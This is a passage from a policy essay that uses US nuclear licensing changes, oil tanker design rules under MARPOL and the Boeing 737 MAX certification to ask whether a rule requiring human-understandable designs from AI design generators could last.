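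Reusing good test data is sensible, since engineers can learn things from running a reactor that they can't learn from calculations. The danger is that the Energy Department becomes a jurisdiction with weaker rules inside the same government. A company could get its first approval from the department, under orders that no longer require a cognizant system engineer, and then present that approval to NRC staff working to a deadline. The staff have the authority to reject it, but they would need time and confidence to reopen a question the department had settled.

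On 12 November the NRC also moved to narrow the ACRS's independent review, announcing that the committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A regulator with a list of permitted AI components would sort its work in much the same way. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts as long as the people who decide what counts as novel have no incentive to classify new technology as familiar.

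The largest proposal, dated 1 July, runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It would change the rules for nearly every stage of a plant's life. In the NRC's announcement (2026), Nieh said that the regulations had not kept pace with new technologies and "our energy needs", and that the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". New technology can justify a different safeguard. Needing more electricity does not make a reactor safer, though it may justify accepting more risk.

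Mike Franovich, an NRC official, told reporters that the agency also wants to stop regulating by exemption because it is inefficient. If staff keep granting the same exemption, turning it into a rule saves everyone work. But it would also end the requirement that applicants justify the exemption for a particular plant.

Several of these changes are not yet final or not yet in force:

| Change | Stage reached |
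|---|---|
| Energy Department orders for pilot reactors | In use, and public since early 2026 |
| Dropping ALARA for NRC licensees | Proposed 1 July 2026, still a proposal in late August |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed 1 July 2026 |
| Use of Energy and War Department authorisations | Final, due to take effect in late November 2026 |
| Faster hearings for contested licences | Final, announced 30 October 2026 |
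| Narrower ACRS reviews | Issued, but not in force before late January 2027 |

Under the new hearing rule, the NRC aims to resolve most licence disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America. The ACRS change will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections.

### Did the rules last because companies built few reactors?

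Design rules most burden companies with new designs. After the 1970s, American companies ordered hardly any reactors, and existing plants already had the required access spaces and shielding, so few firms stood to gain much from looser design rules. By January 2026, ten companies were building 11 designs in the Energy Department's programme, and Amazon, Google and Meta were among the backers of the new generation of small reactors. The timing fits the idea that the rules had lasted partly because few people had a strong reason to oppose them, but does not prove it, since the administration that rewrote the rules was also hostile to regulation in general.

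The history of digital controls is useful because it involves existing plants as well as new ones. Operators of existing plants wanted to modernise their controls, so they did stand to gain from a looser policy, and the NRC loosened it two years before the executive order.

The early 1970s do not fit this explanation well. Utilities were ordering dozens of reactors, yet the government introduced the access requirement and then widened it, so heavy demand for reactors does not loosen rules by itself. Attitudes to regulation were different then, and Congress soon split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over regulation in 1975. The 2025 mission statement partly reverses that separation.

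Strict rules may also have helped keep the number of reactors low by making them expensive to build. A rule that discourages the activity it governs will have fewer opponents with money at stake. An inspectable-design rule would not have this advantage, because many firms already use AI design generators and would notice the restriction immediately. The long life of the nuclear rules is therefore weaker evidence that an inspectable-design rule would survive than it first appears.

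The requirements that federal agencies have moved to drop since 2025 are duties not defined by a number. The NRC has proposed to keep its numerical dose limits but drop the duty to reduce doses further where reasonable. The Energy Department removed the duty to have someone understand each critical system. The access requirement remains, but it applies only to water-cooled reactors, so it does not cover the advanced plant that received the NRC's new construction permit, which is cooled by liquid sodium.

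These are only a few cases, but they suggest that duties that depend on judgement are easier to remove than limits that anyone can measure. An inspectable-design rule would depend on whether a qualified reviewer can understand a design, which people could dispute as easily as they dispute what is reasonable. Complete testing of a simple device leaves much less room for dispute, and the NRC kept that option when it loosened the rest of its policy on digital controls.

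## Oil tankers: a design standard that held despite weak flag states

Unlike the owner of an American reactor, the owner of an oil tanker can escape a country's regulator, at least on paper, by registering the ship in another state without changing its crew or route. Tankers therefore test whether a design rule can survive when firms can move to a weaker jurisdiction. Governments tried two rules against the same oil pollution. Limits on how much oil crews could discharge at sea largely failed, but a rule on how shipyards built the tanks worked.

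### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship flies the flag of the state that registers it, and that state is mainly responsible for making the ship obey international rules. Some states run open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners. A Greek company can register a tanker in Panama, for example, even if the ship never calls there. Critics call this a flag of convenience. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), lists the attractions as low fees, light regulation and opaque ownership.

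A registry earns money from each ship, so a strict one risks losing business to a lax one. By the mid-1990s, regulators worried that more and more owners were registering with flag states that neglected their duties, according to the US National Academies. Ports, certifiers, insurers and the companies that hire tankers also check ships, but the OECD found that they vary in diligence, which leaves owners room to avoid the rules.

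### Two rules against the same pollution

An empty tanker rides too high in the water to sail safely, so its crew takes on seawater as ballast. Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that until the 1950s, crews pumped this water into some of the cargo tanks and washed out the others with more seawater. The oil left on the tank walls, about 0.4% of the cargo or 400 tons on an average tanker, mixed with the water, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Tankers discharged a million tons or more of oil a year this way, about twice as much as accidents released.

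The first kind of rule limits what a crew may discharge. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a tanker may leave no visible oil within 50 miles of land. Farther out, it may discharge up to 60 litres per mile, but no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a ballast voyage. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the voyage limit is 6.7 tons, so a crew that dumped the usual 400 tons would discharge 60 times the limit.

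The second kind of rule governs the ship's design and equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater and have their own pipes, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing sprays the cargo tanks with some of the crude oil they carry, which dissolves the residue so that the crew can pump it ashore. MARPOL requires large tankers built before 1980 to have one or the other. Those built from 1980 to 1982 must have the ballast tanks, and later ones must have both.

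Owners had financial reasons to prefer the discharge limits. Ballast tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states objected to the tanks and, according to Mitchell, accepted them largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

Yet owners complied far better with the expensive equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist, compared the two in "Regime Design Matters" and in a book, both published in 1994. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports his main findings. From 1954 to 1978, when governments relied on discharge limits, tankers released roughly three to thirty times as much oil as the law allowed. Mitchell found compliance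 with the later equipment rule "almost perfect", even though owners had strong incentives not to install the tanks.

The comparison is imperfect because the two results come mostly from different periods, and oil became much more expensive in the 1970s, which gave owners a reason to waste less of it. Compliance with discharge limits also seems to have improved once ships had the equipment. The National Academies' *Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities* assumes that 90% to 99% of tankers, depending on their size, kept to the limits in 1999. But higher oil prices can't explain why owners spent $5 million a ship on ballast tanks, so the design rule was probably the main reason they installed them.

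### Why owners fitted the tanks

A crew can discharge oil at night in mid-ocean, and a patrol aircraft has to find the slick and connect it to a ship. Even when a ship was caught breaking the limit of 60 litres per mile, only its flag state could prosecute, and that government had the least interest in winning the case. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could catch some offenders, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly washed them into the sea. But the oil had usually been discharged outside the exporting state's waters, and that state wanted the tanker's business.

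Anyone who boards a tanker can find out how its tanks are arranged. Under RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*, port inspectors should begin by forming a general impression of the tank layout, the cargoes and the ship's routine. To check the layout, an inspector needs no evidence about what happened at sea and no help from the flag state.

The layout is also fixed once, at the shipyard. If a tanker makes 20 ballast voyages a year for 25 years, its captains have 500 opportunities to break a discharge limit, but its owner has only one good opportunity to leave out the ballast tanks. To do that, the owner needs the cooperation of a shipbuilder, who has other customers and a reputation to protect.

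A classification society, a private organisation that sets construction standards and surveys ships, then has to approve the design. Most flag states also let these societies issue the official certificates. Without a society's approval, an owner will struggle to get ordinary insurance or find an oil company willing to hire the ship. Mitchell (1994) concludes that the rules worked by preventing most violations, which fits how hard it is to get a ship without the right tanks built, insured or hired.

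Certifiers can be careless. In the 1990s, Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations* quoted a complaint that owners and charterers would distrust each other until a certificate was "once again reliable evidence of a vessel's quality". Oil companies responded by sharing their own inspection reports on tankers. A missing ballast tank is hard to hide from their inspectors, so a lenient certifier is little help to an owner whose tanker lacks one.

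Finally, a port can detain a ship that breaks the equipment rule. Downs and colleagues cite Mitchell's estimate that one day's detention cost an owner about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. The tanks cost as much as 250 days of detention, so a short delay would not have persuaded anyone to buy them. But a port could detain the ship until it no longer threatened the sea, and inspectors at the next port would notice the same missing tanks, so an owner who left them out was risking the ship's whole income.

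Scholars disagree about how much the threat of detention mattered. Some argue that states and firms mostly comply with treaties when the rules are clear, violations are easy to see and those who struggle get help, and they treat the tanker case as a model. Downs and colleagues reply that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway, and that costly rules need real penalties. The ballast tanks were expensive, and the penalty for lacking them was much stronger than the penalty for breaking the discharge limits. On this evidence, Downs and colleagues are right about penalties, although detention would have achieved little if inspectors couldn't have seen the tanks.

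It also helped that a powerful country wanted the rule. Mitchell (1993) describes in *Intentional Oil Pollution* how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had more power over other countries. The US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave officers guidance on enforcing ballast-tank and oil-washing requirements under a 1978 American law, alongside the new international standards. Owners could change flags, but few owners of large tankers wanted to lose access to American ports.

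### What a violator can still do

A good design also limits the damage when a crew breaks the rules. The National Academies estimate that a crude oil tanker with segregated ballast or a double hull discharges about 38 tonnes of oil a year if its monitoring equipment fails or the crew bypasses that equipment. A tanker that carries ballast in its cargo tanks would discharge about 500 tonnes.

By 1999 more than two-thirds of tankers had segregated ballast or double hulls, and the National Academies estimated that tankers worldwide discharged about 36,000 tonnes of cargo oil a year in normal operations. In that estimate, the roughly 8% of tankers assumed to be violators account for four-fifths of the discharge. These figures depend on assumed compliance rates, and the older estimate of a million tons used different methods, but the fall is too large to be explained by these limitations alone.

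Requiring equipment does not always work this well. Ships' ballast water can carry living organisms from one sea to another, so regulators now require ships to treat it. Riviera's *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges* argues that the rules approve treatment systems under test conditions but do little to check what those systems discharge in service. A certified system can still work badly. A segregated ballast tank is much harder to get wrong because its water never touches oil and so can't carry any into the sea.

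### Double hulls

Tankers had carried oil directly inside a single hull since 1886, according to the National Academies' *Tank Vessel Design, Operation, and Regulation*. A double hull puts a second wall between the cargo and the sea, with an empty or water-filled space in between, so a rock that tears the outer wall may not reach the oil. In the 1970s, shipping states avoided a double-hull requirement by accepting ballast tanks instead. In March 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude.

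In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers over 5,000 gross tons to have double hulls to carry oil in American waters. Existing single-hull tankers had to leave those waters on a schedule starting in 1995. The United States proposed an international version that November, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted one in March 1992. It applied to new tankers ordered from July 1993, whatever flag they flew. As with car emissions, the rules of a large market raised standards elsewhere. This happened faster with tankers because one ship may serve many countries over its life and can't have a different hull for each.

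The international version was looser in two respects. Single-hull crude tankers could sail until they were 30 years old, and the IMO may accept alternatives to the double hull that protect the sea at least as well. To judge an alternative, officials estimate the chances of different collisions and groundings and calculate how much oil would escape in each. Shipbuilders can therefore use another design without weakening the rule. This works because engineers can calculate how much oil leaks from a hole of a given size, whatever the shape of the hull.

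### Inspection in port

A country's inspection of foreign ships in its own ports is called port state control. In 1982 a group of maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to coordinate these inspections and share the results. Its active members are now Canada and 26 European states. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18%. They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports, mostly for repeated detentions.

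Each flag state goes on a white, grey or black list according to its record over three years. The black list is for flags whose detentions exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. The last term allows for bad luck, so that a small registry doesn't go on the list because of one or two unlucky detentions. Cameroon had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of 15 detentions, and it had 44. To get on the white list, a flag must stay below the same formula with the last two terms subtracted. Liberia's limit was 408 detentions in 6,319 inspections, and it had 276.

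Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest open registries, are all on the white list, and their ships accounted for 35% of inspections in 2025. A flag of convenience therefore no longer necessarily means a bad ship. Ships under a white-list flag can qualify for less frequent inspection, which gives registries a reason to turn away the worst owners. But the standard isn't very demanding. A detention rate of 7% counts as acceptable, although it is well above the current average, and Panama stays on the list with a rate of 5.4%.

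Oil tankers do better in inspections than most ships. Inspectors detained 2.68% of the oil tankers they examined in 2025, compared with 6.78% of general cargo ships. Only about 3% of all the faults they recorded came under MARPOL's rules on oil, while 17% involved fire safety. There were as many faults with fire doors alone, which need maintenance every year and which inspectors keep finding neglected by owners, as there were under the oil rules.

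The overall detention rate has risen from 2.94% in 2020, and the Paris MoU can't attribute the rise to any particular kind of fault. The rate is higher in Black Sea ports, where detentions reached a record 9.07% of ships inspected, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. These figures exclude ships that stay out of the inspectors' ports, and the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass along its members' coasts without stopping at any port there.

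### The shadow fleet

Many of the tankers that avoid those ports carry Russian oil. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted the trade, and a shadow fleet of ageing tankers with hidden owners emerged to carry the oil without Western insurance or oversight. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 such ships worldwide, or 15% to 20% of all tankers. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), sanctioned tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026.

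At first these ships used open registries. Western governments pressured the registries, with some success. CREA reports that Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow tanker, and that Panama has cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025. Many owners then used false flags, claiming registration with a state that had never granted it. A false flag leaves a ship uninsured and legally stateless, and warships may board a ship on the high seas if they reasonably suspect that it has no nationality.

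European navies began to use that power. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) counts about 13 tankers boarded and detained in European or British waters in the first half of 2026. The number of shadow vessels with false flags peaked at 101 in October 2025 and kept falling through the first half of 2026, to 45 at the end of June. In mid-June British forces seized the *Smyrtos*, which they suspect of falsely flying Cameroon's flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) reports that Windward, a maritime data company, found no falsely flagged tanker loading Russian oil in the two months up to early September.

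The oil kept moving because Russia put the ships on its own register. The register grew from 280 vessels in January 2025 to 382 in June 2026, and FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) reports another 86 joining between July and early October. Tankers with a genuine Russian flag aren't stateless, so foreign navies have much less right to board them, and Russian warships have begun to escort some of them. By September, Russian-flagged ships carried 36% of the oil the shadow fleet delivered.

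False flags have also continued to spread elsewhere. The IMO's count of falsely flagged ships of all kinds reached 587 in November 2026, up from 529 in April, though not all of them belong to Russia's shadow fleet (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Some operators set up websites for registries that do not exist.

The *Caroline Bezengi* shows how little protection there can be when such a ship has an accident. The tanker, built in 2001, ran onto rocks off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, inside a marine reserve for humpback whales. The cleanup may cost $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer has come forward.

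A tanker of that size and age must have had a double hull or an approved equivalent when it left the shipyard. It still spilled oil, because a second hull only reduces the risk. An owner who joins the shadow fleet gains nothing by removing a hull or a ballast tank, so most of these ships probably still have the layout that the rules required. They have escaped the rules that depend on regular checks, such as those on maintenance, insurance and liability for accidents.

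Port inspection failed here because the strict countries had stopped buying the oil. A ban from European ports has little effect on a tanker that carries Russian crude to buyers elsewhere. The flag state also had its own reasons to help the ships avoid the rules, whereas most open registries only wanted fees and dropped ships when keeping them became costly.

### Which conditions hold for AI designs

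An inspectable-design rule lacks the ballast-tank rule's biggest advantage, because an inspector can't tell from most finished products whether anyone understands them. The other conditions depend on the product:

| What helped with tankers | Machine part | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can see compliance in the product | Sometimes, if the rule requires standard shapes | No | Only with the source code, and slowly |
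| The design can't easily change after manufacture | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Few places can make it | No | Yes, for advanced chips | No |
| Independent certifiers already check designs | Yes, in aviation, shipping and pressure vessels | Rarely | Rarely |
| Owners need a certificate for insurance | In the same industries | Rarely | Rarely |
| It passes somewhere a state can stop it | Usually | Usually | Often not |

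Large machine parts most resemble tankers. A classification society has already reviewed the floating turbine foundation from Zhejiang University, and nobody could build one in secret or alter it much afterwards. Small parts are harder to control, since thousands of workshops can make a bracket from a design file.

Chip factories could play the role that shipyards play for tankers. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and they could refuse any layout without a reviewer's certificate. The safeguard would then depend almost entirely on the reviewers, and the quality of ship certifiers varies widely. Between 2023 and 2025, Paris MoU inspectors detained ships for faults they blamed on the certifier in 0.14% of inspections involving DNV, a large classification society, and in about 10% of those involving a group of minor certifiers. Port inspectors can catch ships that a bad certifier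 approved, but they would have no comparable way to catch a bad reviewer by examining a finished chip.

Software resembles the oil discharges more than the ballast tanks. A developer can replace an approved program with an unexplained one in any routine update, and customers may notice nothing. The opportunity recurs as often as a captain's once did to open a valve. Regulators could ask developers to record every version, but they would still have to detect unrecorded releases.

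A regulator could make a design standard more likely to hold by requiring features that inspectors can find and test. For example, a machine with an unexplained controller might need a separate, simple circuit that cuts the power above a set temperature. An inspector could check this circuit without understanding the controller. The approach works well only where the feature nearly guarantees the intended result, as a ballast tank does, whereas this circuit would protect people only from overheating.

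The shadow fleet suggests that a large state that wanted the unexplained designs could certify them itself and sell them to customers outside the strict markets, much as Russia gave its flag to tankers that other registries had turned away. Those tankers kept their double hulls when they changed flags, but a firm that moved its AI design generator to such a state could lift the restriction immediately, and nobody might be able to explain any design it produced after that.

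## The Boeing 737 MAX: exemptions and inspection by the manufacturer

Every American airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so Boeing can't avoid its regulator the way a tanker owner can by registering a ship in another country. But Boeing can ask the FAA to excuse a particular aircraft from a particular rule. It did so for the 737 MAX in the 2010s, while competing with a single rival, Airbus, and its own employees carried out much of the safety review on the FAA's behalf. Two 737 MAX jets then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

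### The rival's new engines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was not worried at first. The head of its airliner division told employees in January 2011 that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead of putting new engines on the 737, which dated from 1967. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to say the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By the end of August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of them.

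This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It cites an analyst who estimated that developing a new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the old one. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, airlines had ordered more than 3,600. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each. At that rate, the profit on those orders would be $43 billion to $54 billion.

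In the two-firm game, a firm stops following a rule so that it can take customers from a rival that complies. Boeing instead wanted exceptions to catch up quickly with Airbus, which had gained its lead with better engines. A regulator probably finds such a request harder to refuse, since its own country's manufacturer could otherwise lose the market.

### How a modified aircraft keeps old requirements

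A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before it can sell a new airliner. The FAA keeps tightening its design rules, and a new design has to meet the latest ones. A company that modifies an approved design can instead apply for an amended certificate under the Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101), which works roughly as follows:

1. The FAA decides whether the modification is significant. If it isn't, older rules can still apply.
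2. If it is significant, the changed parts and any parts affected by the change must meet the current rules. Everything else can stay under the old ones.
3. Even for a changed part, the company can ask for an exception if meeting the current rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

In July 2012 the FAA found that the 737 MAX was a significant change. Boeing's application listed 201 differences from the previous model. Even so, the certificate contains exceptions to about 40 regulations, and the aircraft fell under a mix of rules dating from 1967 to 2012.

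One exception concerned crew alerting. When several things fail at once, a modern airliner sorts the warnings and shows the pilots which problem to deal with first. Such systems have been common in new designs since 1982, but the 737 never had one. In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not meet the current rule. It planned to argue that compliance was impractical, with help from the finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and the FAA accepted the argument.

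Regulators can reasonably consider cost, because a rule that made every improvement to an old aircraft too expensive would keep worse aircraft flying for longer. But compliance was expensive largely because Boeing had chosen to keep an old flight deck, so the exception favoured the firm with the older design. Boeing also based its case on estimates made in advance, whereas a nuclear operator seeking relief from a requirement has to show what went wrong when it tried to comply.

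After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes. The rule covers only the parts that a change affects, so nobody had to re-examine the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. They were the same as on the previous 737, although new software now depended on their readings.

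AI design generators could widen this gap because they can produce modifications quickly. If a regulator approved a program of 10,000 lines and the developer then submitted 200 changes of 50 lines each, reviewers might understand every change without anyone understanding the resulting program. The panel proposed evaluating each change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew, which would take far more of the reviewers' time.

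A committee appointed by the US transport secretary asked a range of experts whether a completely new certificate would have made the 737 MAX safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern crew alerting. The engineer is right about the alerts, but the experts may still be right about the new software, which FAA staff misjudged mainly because they knew too little about it.

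### How the manufacturer inspects for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate inspection work to qualified people in industry, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Most other aviation authorities do the same. Under the current system, created in 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside an aircraft manufacturer. The manufacturer draws up certification plans, each explaining how it will show that a part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA keeps some of these tasks and delegates the rest. For a delegated task, a company employee acting as the FAA's authorised representative examines and approves the evidence. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate.

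The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It had originally kept the two safety analyses that covered the new software. In December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other, asked for corrections, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

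The authorised representatives still worked for Boeing. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA had little financial leverage over the company. A settlement that took effect in 2016 resolved 13 enforcement investigations for an initial $12 million, and Boeing would owe up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. By Moody's estimate, Boeing could earn back the first payment by delivering one 737 MAX.

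The safety record is a good argument for delegation. From 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers approved much of their own work, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved in the 737 MAX. Its office supervising Boeing was short of specialists, and some of the office's engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft.

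A rule requiring inspectable designs would be easy to weaken in this way. The people best able to understand a generator's designs will often work for the company that built it, and an understaffed regulator will be tempted to let them decide what counts as understandable. Proposals for outside auditors in AI companies are partly meant to prevent this.

### Software that no regulator saw whole

The 737's wings sit low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines farther forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some manoeuvres, which could lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail.

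As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed in extreme manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one angle sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an air force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls.

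Boeing employees had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unremarkable. Airlines wanted pilots to switch from the older 737 without simulator training, and Boeing had made this a design goal. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that emphasising a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

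Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it repeatedly named the system to regulators and described it as new. This is partly true, since FAA staff saw the stronger version in flight tests, but different groups each received only part of the information. FAA staff and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on features of the 737 MAX that needed attention, and none was about MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

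Several Boeing engineers understood MCAS well, and in December 2015 one of the authorised representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make it malfunction. MCAS would therefore have passed an inspectable-design rule that required only that qualified people be able to understand a design. To catch it, the rule would have to require a particular reviewer to show that they understood the final version together with everything connected to it.

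### The crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people.

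Some experts think the missing alert system would have reduced the pilots' confusion, but nobody can be sure. The evidence that the single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands contributed to the crashes is much stronger. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. In a draft report that it never finished, it found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the regulations. If that finding is right, enforcing the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough.

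By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, well over twice the $7 billion that, by the analyst's figures, it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. The prospect of such a loss seems to have done little to deter the company because the people making decisions did not expect a crash, and a penalty deters a firm only from risks it believes it is taking.

### What happened to the repair

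The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and to stop repeating its commands. These changes addressed the first two safety issues listed in a review by the FAA (2021).

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's input, restricted the FAA's delegation of the review of novel features to manufacturers, and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees could act on its behalf. It also barred the FAA, after 27 December 2022, from certifying another airliner without a modern crew-alerting system.

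Two other versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived. Two days later, President Biden signed a law that exempted them. In return, the law required all versions of the 737 MAX to have an additional source of data on the wing's angle and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. New aircraft would need both starting one year after the MAX 10's certification, and aircraft already in service would have three years.

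The waiver's conditions had real value because they addressed the kind of sensor failure that started both accidents and covered hundreds of existing aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. Keeping the alerts the same also helps pilots who fly several versions of the 737. But the new equipment does not sort multiple warnings by urgency, so it replaces only part of what Congress waived. The timetable was also odd because it ran from the MAX 10's certification, so any delay to that aircraft delayed the safety improvements to the others.

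On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without the four bolts that hold it in place. According to the Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025), the FAA limited production to 38 of the jets a month.

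By then the FAA was signing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, a task it had taken over from Boeing in 2019. The certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA's signature did not prevent the accident because the missing bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall, where neither a government inspector nor a company one could see the fault.

The FAA has since returned the task to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that production quality had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and it let Boeing issue all of these certificates from 20 July 2026. Alternating weeks allow a fairly good comparison, although Boeing knew the FAA was making one. The comparison did not test how well Boeing's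 staff judge a new design, because signing off a newly built aircraft is different from certifying its type, as Airways points out.

Boeing also keeps its wider authorisation to act for the FAA, which the agency renewed for three years in May 2025. Delegation has continued through two crashes, a reform law and a third serious accident. The FAA would need far more engineers to do without it, and Congress has chosen to regulate it rather than end it.

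### A strength requirement from 1930

While the FAA was granting exceptions on crew alerting, it still required airliners to meet a strength standard much older than the 737. 14 CFR 25.303 sets a safety factor of 1.5. An aircraft's structure must carry the largest load expected in service, called the limit load, without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking. If the hardest expected manoeuvre puts 2.5 times the aircraft's weight on the wings, they must hold 3.75 times its weight.

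The 1.5 factor of safety comes from the early days of military aviation. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) describes how engineers in the 1920s and early 1930s designed for only three situations: starting to pull out of a dive, finishing the pull-out, and flying upside down. They spread the loads over the wings without considering aerodynamics, and the loads they designed for varied by type of aircraft. The US Army Air Corps formally adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and a single factor gave all types a common standard. Airliners still use 1.5, though materials and calculation methods have changed greatly since then. Over much of the same period, ASME cut its factor for ordinary pressure vessels from 5 to 3.5.

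In February 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 until it broke, at about 1.45 times the limit load, some 3% short of the required 1.5. Airbus strengthened the wing, adding about 30 kilograms, rather than argue that no A380 would ever meet such a load or that so small a shortfall hardly mattered. Regulators kept the requirement at 1.5 but used judgement in deciding how Airbus could prove that it met it. They did not make Airbus break a second wing, and accepted calculations, checked against the first test, that the stronger wing would reach 1.5.

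### Why the number held

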